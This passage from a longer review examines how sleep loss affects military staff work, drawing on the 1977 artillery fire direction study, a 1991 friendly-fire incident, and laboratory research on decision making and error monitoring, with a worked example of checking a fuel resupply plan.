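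The slowing also leaves less time for rest. In *Dynamic changes in work/rest duty cycles in a study of sleep deprivation*, Babkoff, Thorne and colleagues tested ten people every hour for 72 hours, in what looks like the same experiment. The tests took about 30 minutes at first, and the subjects had the remainder of each hour free. As they went without sleep, the time they needed grew at an accelerating rate, and it grew proportionally more for the longer tests than for the shorter ones. An officer who has to clear a set of reports every hour would lose his breaks in the same way.

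Sleep loss can reduce accuracy even in the laboratory. In *The Topology of Performance Curves During 72 Hours of Sleep Loss*, Babkoff, Mikulincer and colleagues had people search a display for items they were holding in memory. Accuracy fell over the 72 hours, and the size of the fall depended on how much they had to remember. The researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well a person tells targets from other items, separately from his general readiness to answer "yes". d′ declined steadily. Readiness to answer "yes" rose and fell with the time of day but showed no steady trend, so growing caution does not explain the loss. An officer who carries several figures in his head while he scans a supply table is doing something similar, and he could reduce the load by writing them down.

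### The 1977 fire direction study

For a long time it was unclear whether these findings applied to trained people doing their own jobs. Johnson and Naitoh, in *The Operational Consequences of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Deficit*, reviewed the evidence for aircrew and concluded that 36 to 48 hours awake had produced no consistent decline in performance in operational studies, although laboratory studies had found declines on certain tasks. The effects depended heavily on the task, the setting and the person.

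In 1977 two army laboratories and a navy one tried to combine the realism of a field exercise with laboratory measurement. They studied the fire direction centre, the small team that works out where artillery should point when the gun crews can't see the target. Banderet, Stokes and colleagues described the study in *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)* (1980) and more fully in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (1981).

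Four five-man teams from the 82nd Airborne Division took part, all volunteers aged 18 to 24. In each team, a radio operator took down messages and decoded the target's coordinates. Two chart operators plotted the target separately and measured its range and direction, and one of them also calculated a correction for the difference in height between the target and the guns. A sergeant, whose job title was "computer", turned these measurements into settings for the guns, and an officer supervised and double-checked. They did everything by hand, with charts, slide rules and printed scales.

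The teams worked in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber. Role players sent them messages over three simulated radio nets, answered the telephone as gun crews and played the sound of firing. Every six-hour block of the script contained equivalent demands, so the researchers could compare a team's first hours with its last. At the end of each block, the teams spent about 48 minutes on a simulated move, when they ate, filled in questionnaires and gave urine samples.

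Every team had a five-hour orientation and three eight-hour days of practice. The long runs began at 0700, and the researchers told everyone not to sleep or set up shifts. They told Teams 1 and 4 that the run could last 86 hours. Team 1 stopped at 0700 after 48 hours, when a very sleepy chart operator decided to quit and the officer withdrew the whole team. Team 4 withdrew at 0400 after 45 hours. Teams 2 and 3 worked for 38 hours, rested for 34 and then worked another 38. Team 3 lost a chart operator six hours into its second run, and the officer took over his chart.

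The researchers measured errors in mils, the unit in which gunners express angles. A full circle has 6,400 mils, so one mil is about 0.056 degrees. An error of one mil shifts a shot sideways by about a metre for every kilometre it travels. Answers within 3 mils of the correct one counted as accurate.

### What held and what slipped

Some calls for fire concerned targets the team had never heard of and required an immediate answer. Accuracy on these requests generally held until the end, even in the teams that withdrew, but the teams became slower. Follow-up adjustments to a target had taken about 30 seconds at the start, and three of the four teams slowed by more than 35 percent, to over 40 seconds. The video recordings show that the men sometimes took longer over their own steps and relied more on the team's double checks. This matches the laboratory pattern of giving up speed to protect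 accuracy, and the conditions favoured it. Someone on the radio demanded each answer, the work was short and familiar, and the role players complained if the data came late or were more than 30 mils off.

Preplanned targets required more foresight. The team received a coded message about a target it might later be asked to hit, worked out the settings, added correction factors and sent the result to the guns. It got no feedback on how well it had done this. At least 15 minutes usually passed before a role player called for fire on the target, and for many targets the call never came. If the guns already had the settings, the team could respond within seconds.

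On these targets all four teams were less accurate, and Teams 1 and 4 made steadily more errors of 7 to 14 mils, which would put a shell roughly 35 to 70 metres to one side at a range of five kilometres. Most of these errors came from omitted correction factors, many of which the teams left out deliberately to save time. They had fallen behind on their preparation, so when the call came they had to calculate on the spot, with 20 to 60 seconds allowed instead of the 60 to 180 for an unplanned target.

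The delays also grew, most when several requests overlapped. After about 45 hours, Team 1's median response in these busy periods took more than 300 seconds, while artillery doctrine required less than 20. Much of this delay arose because the team had failed, hours earlier, to process targets it might need later. A headquarters could build up the same kind of backlog during a quiet evening and discover it only when the orders are due.

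Team 1 also made a greater number of serious errors between 24 and 48 hours, though the other three teams showed no such increase. These errors ranged from 30 to 1,798 mils, and the largest would point a gun about 100 degrees the wrong way. Banderet and colleagues would have expected the team, and especially the officer and the sergeant, to notice errors of this size. The men miscopied coordinates, misread scales, named the wrong propellant charge, sent the data for another target and reversed digits as they read figures to the guns. Reversing two digits also turned 21,600 litres into 12,600 in the invented resupply plan.

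In Team 4, two operators plotted the same targets on separate charts, so plotting mistakes showed up as disagreements. As the hours passed, the chance that the first operator would plot a target inaccurately rose from 8 percent to 36 percent. Each disagreement took up the time of both operators and the officer while the sergeant waited. After 36 hours, the second operator also completed fewer of the height corrections. Only he calculated these, so comparing the charts couldn't reveal one he had left out.

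### The steps nobody asked for

About two and a half hours into each block, the sergeant was supposed to update 12 preplanned targets with new weather corrections. Updating was the only preplanned-target task that one man did alone. The table gives the percentage of each task that the teams never completed in the first 36 hours.

| Team | Preparing new targets | Announcing priority targets | Revising targets after a move | Updating for weather |
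|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 9 | 27 | 28 | 86 |

Every team did worst at updating, but sleep loss cannot be the whole reason. Team 1 did no updating in 36 hours, even on the first morning, when the men were fresh. Team 4 gave it up after a token effort. Nobody asked for the updates or commented on them, and leaving them out caused errors of only 3 to 10 mils, so a busy sergeant could reasonably put them last. He also worked alone, and the study can't separate the effect of that from these other reasons.

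Other changes over time are better evidence that tiredness had an effect. Team 3's updating got worse after 18 hours in both of its runs. Team 4's radio operator left about 30 percent of the reports on friendly units' positions undecoded at the start and about 80 percent by the end. Decoding these reports was another job for one man, and neglecting it had little consequence. But he went on decoding almost all of the preplanned targets, which his teammates were waiting for.

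The sergeants left out even steps that took seconds. At any time two of the preplanned targets had priority, and when these changed, the sergeant had to tell the gun crews. In most cases where he failed to, the firing data were already available and he only needed to announce a target number. Three of the four sergeants failed more often as the hours passed. Banderet and colleagues suspected that the men were so absorbed in catching up on their preparation that they missed the radio message or forgot it.

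Manning distinguishes forced-paced work, which someone else demands, from self-paced work, which people must organise for themselves. In his account of the study, the teams kept answering calls for fire but neglected map-keeping, logs and advance preparation. He saw the same pattern while following American artillery units in Germany in 1978. Gun crews kept delivering timely and accurate fire, but they put up camouflage nets slowly or not at all and left machine guns unmanned. He warned that headquarters could neglect planning in the same way, because good planning ought to be self-paced.

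This is compatible with the finding that people protect their accuracy when they can set their own pace. Being able to take his time helps a tired person finish a sum correctly once he has started it, but he may never start it if nobody is waiting for the result. Usually nobody is waiting for a check of a colleague's arithmetic, so a tired officer may skip it unless a routine or a senior officer demands it.

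The evidence for this is thin. There were only four teams, and the two that deteriorated most had been less skilled at the start. They were also the two that expected to work for up to 86 hours, so inexperience, dread of the long run and lack of sleep may all have contributed to their decline. Banderet and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in training and organisation. No team worked through the same script in shifts with normal sleep, which would have shown how much of the decline came from lack of sleep and how much from the length of the work. On the other hand, the tent was warm and well lit and nobody had to dig or carry anything, so a real battle could be harder.

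Later summaries oversimplify the results. Belenky and colleagues write that the teams could derive accurate firing data throughout the 36 hours with no impairment, which fits the immediate requests but not the preplanned targets. Their account of tired teams firing on a hospital without question concerns judgement more than arithmetic. The mortar manual, by contrast, warns that the calculations of tired teams are likely to be "wrong as well as slow". Each description fits only part of the data, because the teams mostly got the calculations right when someone was waiting for them but left out corrections when they rushed.

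### Checking a figure that is already there

The artillery teams produced figures, whereas an officer who checks a plan receives them from someone else. Gun crews will ask for settings if the fire direction team produces none, but a fuel paragraph looks the same whether or not the officer has checked it. Updating was the team's closest task to checking, because it improved figures that should already have been at the guns, and nobody complained when the sergeant skipped it. Still, updating meant applying new weather data, not looking for mistakes.

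The drafter of the resupply plan wrote 12,600 litres instead of the 21,600 the battalion needs, then planned the convoy around the wrong total. If each tanker holds 9,000 litres, 12,600 litres fits into two tankers, so the plan lists two tankers and two crews, and the movement table gives road space for two. An officer who compares these lines will find that they all match, even though the battalion needs three tankers.

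The quickest exact check is to redo the sum from the inputs, which gives a total 9,000 litres higher than the draft's. The difference suggests that two neighbouring digits were swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

A rough estimate can expose the error with less work. If the officer rounds 120 litres down to 100, then 60 × 100 × 3 is 18,000, far above 12,600. He could also divide the draft total by 60 vehicles and three days, which gives 70 litres per vehicle per day, little more than half the planning rate. A supply officer who has seen many such plans may feel that 12,600 is too small before he calculates anything. Rough checks put less load on short-term memory than exact ones, so sleep loss might impair them less at 0400, but this is a guess based on the laboratory work on memory load.

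The mistake may stay hidden for days after the plan goes out. If the crews fill both tankers out of habit, the battalion receives 18,000 litres, which lasts two and a half days, so the shortage does not appear until the third afternoon. By then, nobody has much reason to trace it to a total that an officer approved before dawn three days earlier.

### Tests of tired checkers

Studies that test whether tired people can find errors planted in documents are hard to find, even outside the military, and none appears to have used staff officers. The closest studies test only parts of this task.

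One of these parts is keeping one's place, which psychologists call placekeeping. An officer who answers the radio halfway through checking a supply table has to resume at the right line. Medical Xpress (2019) reported an experiment at Michigan State University in which sleep deprivation doubled the odds of a placekeeping error and tripled the number of lapses in attention. If the same holds for checking a long table, a tired officer would be more likely to skip a row after an interruption and believe he had checked it. The experiment tested how well people carried out a procedure themselves, so the doubling can't be used to estimate how many errors a checker would miss.

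Earlier work from the same university had a similar result. Half of the participants stayed awake overnight in the laboratory and the others slept at home. Everyone had met the required standard in the evening, but in the morning about 15 percent of the sleepless group failed it, compared with 1 percent of those who had slept. MSUToday (2018) quotes the researcher Kimberly Fenn as saying that about 11 surgical sponges are left inside patients every day. A sponge count is a numerical check with a fixed procedure, much like recomputing every total in a plan. However, Fenn's figure does not show how many of these mistakes involve a tired team.

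Research on proofreading has mostly used rested readers. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* summarises earlier findings that people detect spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning or grammar. A spelling mistake sits inside one word, and readers notice it more or less automatically. To find an error of meaning, they have to combine several words or sentences, which takes attention, and noise makes them worse at it. The wrong fuel total is one of the harder errors, because 12,600 is a well-formed number and an officer can only tell that it is wrong by checking it against the number of vehicles, the daily rate and the number of days. Since sleep loss weakens attention and an operations centre is noisy, a tired officer could correct every typing mistake on the page and still approve the total. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

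Like headquarters staff, hospital staff work through the night and check each other's figures, such as drug doses. In *Sleep and errors in a group of Australian hospital nurses at work*, 41 nurses kept daily logbooks for a month, recording their sleep, their own errors and near errors, and errors they saw other people make. Struggling to stay awake was the strongest predictor of error, followed by stress, and the nurses slept less on workdays when they reported an error than on days off. Because the logbooks include only errors that somebody noticed, they cannot be used to calculate what share of all errors the nurses detected.

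The mortar manual's remedy is to have other members of the unit cross-check all firing calculations, sight settings and map coordinates. The benefit depends on how independently they work. If two tired officers each miss half the errors and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both, and a third such officer would cut that to an eighth. Two officers reading the same draft at the same hour are unlikely to be that independent. The matching tanker lines can mislead both, and the second may read less carefully because the first has already signed.

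The two chart operators avoided part of this problem because each plotted the target himself before anyone compared the results. A staff could do the same with important totals by giving the second officer the number of vehicles, the daily rate and the number of days, but not the draft answer. He would then have to produce a figure, and if he didn't, the omission would be obvious. His answer would still be wrong if the drafter had given him the wrong number of vehicles.

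## Judging whether a claim can be true

An officer who knows roughly how many vehicles the battalion has can spot a wrong vehicle count in a fuel calculation, which redoing the arithmetic would not reveal. This plausibility check depends on what the officer knows, and much of what a staff needs to know is only a few hours old.

### The bridge at 0400

In the resupply example, suppose the patrol reported the destroyed bridge at 2200 and gave its map coordinates. The radio operator wrote the report in the log, and somebody then had to mark it on the map. The officer who checks the plan at 0400 sees only the bridge's name in the route paragraph.

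He can miss the error in several ways. If nobody marked the map, he may carefully check the route against it and still approve the plan, because the map shows an intact bridge. A second officer using the same map would agree with him. If the map is up to date, he may read past the name without checking the map. He may have heard the report himself at 2200 and never connected the coordinates with the name in the plan. Or he may remember the report and still think of the river as easy to cross, because convoys have used that bridge all week.

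To judge whether a claim can be true, an officer needs an accurate map and enough vigilance to check it. Even then, the officer may have reason to doubt the claim but can't rule it out, because the patrol may have reported the wrong bridge or engineers may have repaired the bridge by midnight.

The supply officer can also check whether the fuel total is plausible, but he does so using a consumption rate he has known for months. The bridge was intact yesterday, so to judge a claim about it he has to replace what he knew with newer information. Sleep researchers similarly distinguish between tasks whose rules and facts stay fixed and tasks in which they change, and sleep loss seems to affect the two differently.

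### Firing on a hospital

The best-known military report of tired people failing a plausibility check concerns the 1977 fire direction study, in which four artillery teams worked without sleep for up to 48 hours. According to Belenky and colleagues' chapter on continuous combat, the teams were supposed to keep a situation map and "clear" each target by checking that it was not a hospital, school or church. Early in the simulation, when the researchers called for fire on a hospital, the teams checked the map, recognised the target and questioned the request. After about 24 hours they stopped updating the map, and later they fired without hesitation, whatever the target was.

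The chapter doesn't say how many teams did this, how often the researchers made such a call, or at what hour the teams stopped objecting. It cites the 1981 article on the study, but neither that article nor the 1980 paper mentions a hospital. The table compares the four accounts, all by people from the laboratories that ran the study.

| Account | Keeping the map | Judging the target |
|---|---|---|
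| Banderet and colleagues, 1980 | No findings | Errors by two teams "endangered" friendly troops |
| Banderet and colleagues, 1981 | One radio operator left about 80 percent of position reports undecoded by the end | The same team's officer watched for targets in restricted areas until he agreed that "the men have had it" |
| Belenky and colleagues, 1987 | The teams no longer kept their maps up to date towards the end | Targets became "simply grid coordinates" |
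| Belenky and colleagues, after the 1991 Gulf War | The teams stopped after about 24 hours | The teams fired on a hospital without question |

The hospital detail therefore first appears at least 14 years after the experiment. It may still come from a real observation. Walter Reed researchers helped design and run the study, and the 1981 article left out their data. The script also included occasional "nonstandard" missions meant to draw special responses from the teams, and a call for fire on a hospital would have suited that purpose. But a general remark about grid coordinates may instead have become a more vivid story as people retold it.

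Other details in the later accounts also call for caution. The 1987 review states that every team chose to withdraw within 48 hours, but two of the four completed both of their planned 38-hour runs. The chapter says the teams in general stopped preparing targets on receipt after about a day, but in the original data the same two teams prepared their targets as quickly at the end of their first run as at the beginning.

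The 1981 article describes the behaviour of only one officer, and his case may even count against the hospital story. He agreed that his men had "had it" when his sergeant said so, and the 1980 paper records that the sergeant prompted the decision to withdraw. If these were the same conversation, the officer kept paying attention to restricted targets until his team withdrew after 45 hours. The hospital report is best treated as an anecdote from researchers who had access to the study rather than as one of its measured results.

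Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show that tired people lose the ability to recognise a bad target. Belenky and colleagues report that the teams had no current map to check the target against. A rested team with the same map might also have fired. The failure would then have begun hours earlier, when the teams neglected the map. To show that judgement had suffered, the researchers would have had to give a tired team an up-to-date map and then call for fire on the hospital.

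Banderet and colleagues had the same difficulty with the officer of the team that withdrew after 45 hours. His performance declined, but they could not tell whether he was too tired to do his job or whether his men's work had deteriorated too much for one person to supervise.

### A friendly-fire incident in 1991

Belenky also debriefed American soldiers after friendly-fire incidents in the 1991 ground war against Iraq, and the chapter describes one of the incidents. A platoon of six Bradleys, armoured vehicles that carry infantry, had been operating for more than 48 hours with brief, broken sleep. At dusk it received orders to halt and form a screen line, a row of vehicles whose crews watch for the enemy. The crews expected to stay there until morning, with other Bradley platoons on both sides and tanks some distance behind.

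At about 0100 the crews saw hot spots in their thermal sights moving towards the line. They watched but did nothing until the hot spots ran into the line and turned out to be six Iraqi armoured personnel carriers. The Iraqis were still driving in column and were presumably just as surprised. The Americans destroyed all six vehicles, and no Iraqis survived. During the fight, the two Bradleys at the left end of the line manoeuvred among the first burning Iraqi vehicles. One or two Bradleys at the right end mistook them for Iraqi vehicles and destroyed them, but both crews escaped unhurt.

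The crews on the right had followed the rule "if it's in front of us it dies," which Belenky considered tactically sound. They believed they were firing forward, but they had turned and were firing along their own line. They could still aim and shoot accurately, but they applied a sensible rule to an outdated picture of their position. An officer makes the same kind of error when he approves a route because yesterday's map shows a bridge that is no longer there.

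This evidence is seriously limited because the soldiers reported their own sleep and nobody measured it, and because there is no comparison case. Rested crews might also have lost their bearings at night, among burning vehicles, with an enemy column cutting across the line at an angle. Other platoons probably slept as little without firing on each other, but debriefings that start from friendly-fire incidents leave them out. Belenky claimed only that the incident was consistent with the known effects of sleep loss, and he could not explain why the crews had watched the hot spots for so long without acting.

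In *Cognitive Readiness in Network-Centric Operations*, Wesensten, Belenky and Balkin (2005) draw a broader conclusion from the debriefings: friendly-fire incidents often result from a loss of situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of where he is and what is happening around him. They do not give the number of incidents or compare the sleep of the crews involved with that of other crews. Belenky co-wrote the article, so it also cannot count as independent confirmation.

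In their article, they suggested that networks showing every soldier the same digital map might offset some effects of sleep loss. A tired soldier who sees the enemy from further away has more time to decide what to do. In a headquarters, a shared map could show everyone the destroyed bridge at the same time, but someone would still have to enter the patrol's report, and the officer checking the route would still have to take it seriously.

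It is also hard to prove that sleep loss contributed to a civilian disaster. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* (Smithies, Toth and colleagues, 2021) cites the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger, which noted that key managers had slept very little before the teleconference about whether to launch. Their tiredness may have contributed to the decision, but nobody can know what they would have decided after a full night's sleep.

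### Changing one's mind

Experiments can supply the missing comparison. Harrison and Horne, sleep researchers at Loughborough University in England, suspected that the usual laboratory tests overlooked the kind of thinking managers and commanders need in a crisis. They adapted a realistic marketing game in which players had to think flexibly and revise their plans as new information came in. They reported the result in the title of their paper, *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999).

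The game resembles staff work more than a reaction-time test does, because in both, a decision that was right earlier can become wrong. But the players were making plans, not looking for errors in someone else's. A player who does poorly may also have missed the new information, forgotten it, or understood it and stuck to the old plan.

Harrison and Horne (2000) reviewed the wider literature in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*. They concluded that short periods without sleep do not impair performance on complex tasks that follow rules and have one logical answer, apparently because people find these tasks interesting and make an extra effort. Even with that effort, sleep loss impaired decisions that involved surprises, new ideas, revised plans, distraction or communication with others, all of which can occur in an operations centre at night. They also noted that few studies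 had used realistic or high-level decisions, so their conclusion rested on a small part of the research.

The psychologist Paul Whitney and his colleagues at Washington State University studied how people learn that a situation has changed. The university's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* gives the example of a surgeon who notices a change in a patient's vital signs mid-operation and has to choose a new course. The laboratory version is called reversal learning. People learn by trial and error which responses earn a reward, and then the researchers switch the rule. The only sign of the switch is that responses that used to work now fail.

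People who have gone without sleep are slower to learn from the outcomes of their choices. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* describes this effect as "feedback blunting". Outcomes make less of an impression on sleep-deprived people, as shown by weaker skin conductance responses (small changes in sweating that accompany emotional arousal). If the same happens with reports, a tired officer could react less strongly to news that a bridge is down than he would when rested. The comparison is limited, however, because reversal learning tasks give feedback repeatedly, while a patrol may report the bridge only once.

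The same paper reports a different pattern in people who sleep too little night after night, which is the more common condition in headquarters. They still responded to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over several trials, and so favored whichever choice had just been rewarded. The researchers offer this only as a possible interpretation. If it is correct, a single welcome message, such as a report of a clear road, could outweigh several earlier warnings in a staff's judgment.

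The Iowa Gambling Task tests a related skill. People draw cards from several decks and gradually learn that the decks with the most tempting wins lose money in the long run. In *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, 34 healthy volunteers played it once when rested and again after 49.5 hours awake. When rested, they quickly learned to avoid the risky decks, but after two nights without sleep their choices followed a very different pattern. Other studies have found that sleep-deprived players are slower to settle on the good decks.

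Bad news may be a particular problem. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that after as little as eight hours of sleep deprivation, people made poorer use of losses to guide their next choice. A report that a bridge has been destroyed is also bad news, but it is a plain statement. Understanding it should be easier than learning from a series of losses which deck of cards to avoid.

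*The Effects of Two Types of Sleep Deprivation on Visual Working Memory* reports tests of 44 adults after either one night awake or four nights of four hours in bed, and also after six nights of nine hours in bed. Neither kind of sleep loss reduced the number of items people could hold in mind. The night awake made them worse at ignoring distracting items, while the four short nights generally did not. An officer who has been up all night may therefore remember as much of the log as usual but be worse at ignoring irrelevant entries.

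*Partial sleep in the context of augmentation of brain function* summarises the other result, from Maddox and colleagues. They asked people to sort items into categories by combining several features, none of which gives the answer alone. Sleep loss impaired some people and not others. Judging a report can be a similar task, for instance when the source, the time and the wording each seem acceptable but look odd together. A staff's average score could therefore hide the difference between an officer who still does this well at 0400 and one who can't.

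### Telling friend from foe

One experiment with soldiers separates fixed from changing information more clearly than the games do. Smith and colleagues (2019), whose study Smithies and colleagues include in their review, tested 15 active-duty soldiers. The soldiers first slept normally, averaging 7.7 hours, and then had only two hours in bed on each of two nights. In a marksmanship test, colours marked the targets as friends or foes. The colours kept their meaning throughout the easy version but changed meaning often in the hard version, so soldiers had to remember which colour was currently hostile.

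In the easy version, the soldiers made about as many errors after short sleep as before. In the hard version, they made more errors after both the first and second short nights. They also detected fewer high-value targets, which only the hard version included, after the second night. In both versions, they hit the enemy targets as accurately as when rested. This resembles the 1991 incident, in which the crews aimed accurately at the wrong vehicles.

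The soldiers always took the rested tests first, so practice should have improved their later scores. Practice therefore cannot explain the extra errors in the hard version, but it could have hidden a decline in the easy one. With only 15 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, and a significant result in only one version doesn't prove that the two effects differ. The hard version demanded more memory as well as more flexibility. Still, this is better evidence than a comparison between separate studies, because both versions involved the same soldiers, weapon and nights of short sleep.

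A plan raises the same difficulty if the staff has recently reclassified a road, a unit or a crossing. When a safe route is closed, for example, the officer has to apply the new meaning to a name he has read as harmless for days.

### Failed judgement or missed information

Researchers disagree about why tired people make such errors. One side attributes them to the effect of sleep loss on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which supports planning, anticipation and changing course. Wesensten and colleagues argue that sleep loss selectively reduces activity there and so weakens the judgement commanders depend on. Belenky and colleagues cite early brain scans from Walter Reed showing that after 48 hours awake, people's brains used less glucose, their main fuel, especially in the frontal areas. They did not determine whether the brain had become less able to use glucose or was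 doing less work.

Much of the evidence contradicts this view's prediction that sleep loss does the most damage to the most complex thinking. Smithies and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Lowe and colleagues, which found that short sleep harmed sustained attention more than performance on complex tasks. In 1988, Horne observed that total sleep loss had little effect on reading comprehension, intelligence tests and decision making until the second night. He thought that people put extra effort into absorbing tasks, and that dull tests measured motivation more than ability.

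The participants and amounts of sleep in the review by Smithies and colleagues are the most similar to those in a headquarters. The review covers 14 studies of 246 people in demanding occupations, including soldiers, doctors, athletes and refinery operators, who had two to six hours of sleep or time in bed a night for one to seven nights. The reviewers grouped the tasks by what they required, and some studies fell into more than one group.

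| Kind of task | Studies | People | Effect of short sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and monotonous | 9 | 117 | Usually worse on laboratory tests, but worse on only one of three job tasks |
| Complex, with fixed rules | 7 | 153 | Worse in two studies, better in one and mostly unchanged in the others |
| Complex, with changing rules | 4 | 67 | Worse in two studies, unchanged in one and better in one because of practice |

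These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of judgement. After a night with three hours in bed, for instance, 22 marines were as accurate as before on a logical reasoning test and on exercises in remembering details and following directions. But in the Canadian command-post experiment, the women's logical reasoning suffered mainly because they slowed down. A test that counts only the percentage of correct answers would miss most of that loss, yet slower reasoning would matter to an officer with an hour to check a long plan.

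Those who doubt the prefrontal account attribute many of the failures to lapses, which easily explain the decline on dull tasks. Lapses can also produce errors that look like bad judgement, especially when information changes during a task, because one missed update can affect many later decisions. If the radio operator lapses for five seconds at 2200 and misses the name of the bridge, the map stays wrong all night, and every officer who consults it will reach the wrong conclusion by sound reasoning. In the friend-or-foe test, a soldier who missed one change of colour could then make a series of errors.

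The researchers who studied negative feedback suggest that poor vigilance may link sleep loss to bad decisions, which supports the lapse account. But they found that participants made less use of losses after eight hours, while a decline in vigilance appeared consistently only at 15 to 20 hours. If that order is right, lapses cannot be the whole cause, although a vigilance test may take longer to pick up a small change.

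Brain imaging evidence is also inconclusive. Smithies and colleagues describe studies in which tired people kept up their performance on complex tasks by using additional brain areas, even though the prefrontal cortex was less active. According to recent work they cite, this compensation helps people keep the task and related information in mind but makes it harder to replace that information. This would explain why tired people can often still reason under fixed rules but have trouble when the rules change, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

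*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* argues for a third explanation, a memory failure in which tired people do not link separate pieces of information, such as a choice and its outcome. It compares them to patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is essential for forming new memories. These patients can reason well but do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, and sleep-deprived people show a similar pattern. A poor score on the task is therefore weak evidence for prefrontal damage in particular. In the resupply plan, the officer would know that a patrol had found a bridge down and would know which bridge was on the route, but he would not connect the two.

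The claim that sleep loss makes people worse at replacing old information with new fits the marketing game, reversal learning and the soldiers' errors. The broader claim that it disables judgement in general is hard to defend against the evidence. Even the narrower claim rests on little data, since only four studies in the 2021 review, with 67 people in total, tested changing rules. Two of them found no decline, but one of those used a measure that its own researchers considered too coarse.

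The conditions of those studies may also have improved the tired participants' results. In one, infantrymen could earn a long weekend's leave by keeping up their standards, and in another the best performers among the medical residents received 100 Canadian dollars. Smithies and colleagues included only studies that tested people at the same time of day before and after short sleep, so that the body clock would not affect the results, and they call their findings a "best case outcome". An officer trying to find the bridge at 0400 has no such reward and is working in the circadian low.

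What would help the officer depends on which explanation is right. If lapses are the main problem, he should find the error far more often when he has to tick off each place name against a current map on which the destroyed bridge is marked. If he fails to link the report with the plan, writing the bridge's name beside its coordinates in the log should help. If he has trouble giving up an old belief, both measures may fail, because he could see the mark and assume that engineers have already repaired the bridge.

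## Whether tired people know they are making mistakes

An officer who can no longer read a plan properly at 0400 does less harm if he knows it. He can go over the route twice, ask a colleague to redo the totals, or tell the chief of staff that nobody has really checked the document. To do any of this, he has to judge himself correctly. He can do so in several ways, which sleep loss does not affect equally: noticing that he has just written down a wrong figure, sensing that an answer may be wrong, or realising that he is too tired to review anything.

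### Noticing a slip

Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) write in *Errors and Action Monitoring* that people detect most of their own errors, often very quickly. Their example is a French traffic controller who, in August 1985, signalled a train to leave Assier station on schedule although a late train was still coming the other way on the single track. He realised his mistake almost at once but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died in the collision.

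In one experiment, people took 382 milliseconds on average to respond correctly to a signal, but only 179 to correct a wrong response. That was too little time to look at the signal again and work out the answer, so they must have relied on some internal cue that the response was wrong.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two changes in voltage after a mistake. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip that starts around the moment of the wrong response and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. It occurs whether or not the person notices the mistake. The error positivity (Pe) is a rise 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake. It is larger when the person notices the mistake, and sometimes occurs only then. Researchers therefore treat the ERN as a sign that the brain has detected an error and the Pe as a sign that the person is aware of it.

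Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on sleep loss in *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*. Two brain signals that follow an error, the error-related negativity (ERN) and the error positivity (Pe), were often smaller after sleep loss. The ERN shrank in six of the ten studies that measured it. The Pe shrank in five of nine, stayed the same in three and grew in one. When the reviewers pooled the seven studies with usable data, both signals were smaller after sleep loss. The subjects were mostly aged 18 to 25 and had usually been awake for about 24 hours. Many did the flanker task, in which they reported the direction of a central arrow and ignored the arrows on either side.

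Experiments by Hsieh, Asaoka, Kusztor, Gossard and their colleagues, all covered in the review, show how much the results vary.

| Experiment | People | Sleep loss | ERN | Pe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh, 2007 | 16 | 24 hours awake | Smaller, but only when the arrows conflicted | No change |
| Hsieh, 2010 | 24 | 24 hours awake | Smaller, except in people who could earn money for doing well | Smaller |
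| Asaoka, 2012 | 20 | 22 hours awake | No change | No change |
| Kusztor, 2019 | 24 | 24 hours awake | No change | Smaller |
| Gossard, 2019 | 18 | Nine nights of 4 hours | Smaller | Smaller |

Some of the variation may come from motivation, as the 2010 experiment suggests, or from training. *Acute Sleep Deprivation Impairs Motor Inhibition in Table Tennis Athletes* reports that the ERN shrank after sleep deprivation in ordinary subjects but not in table tennis players. However, the players' ERN was already smaller than the ordinary subjects' when both groups were rested, so it had less room to shrink. Long work also reduces the ERN, even without sleep loss. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, found a smaller ERN in people whose fatigue session included an hour of continuous vigilance testing. An officer at the end of a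 long shift may therefore have a smaller ERN even if he slept well the night before.

In *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026) reviewed 82 studies of total sleep deprivation, but they contradict themselves on which signal weakens more. In the results section, they call the evidence for a weakened ERN strong and the findings on the Pe more variable. In the discussion, they say that the Pe shrinks more reliably, and that a tired person's brain still registers an error quickly but the person often doesn't become aware of it. The counts in the 2021 review, six of ten and five of nine, don't favour either version.

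Sleep loss could shrink the measured Pe without making people notice fewer errors. Researchers average the voltage over many mistakes. If the Pe comes a little early after one mistake and a little late after the next, the average flattens, even though each single response is as large as before. Boardman and colleagues point out that sleep loss may make the timing less regular, in which case a smaller Pe could mean only that awareness comes at more variable times.

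Behaviour after a mistake is more direct evidence, but few studies have measured it. In a 2009 experiment by Hsieh's group, 16 people corrected fewer of their errors after a night awake and took longer over each correction. In the 2007 experiment, participants corrected fewer errors only when the arrows conflicted, and their corrections were no slower. Their Pe did not change, so this brain signal did not reflect the drop in corrections.

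In a 2013 dissertation with a similar result, Lust asked people to judge each of their own responses. Those who were short of sleep recognised their correct responses as well as the others did but more often mistook an error for a correct response. Their ERN and Pe did not differ from those of the others. Boardman and colleagues class these judgements as self-assessment and conclude that nobody has yet shown whether sleep loss makes more errors go unnoticed. Lust's result suggests that it does, though it comes from one unusual task, in which people identified weapons.

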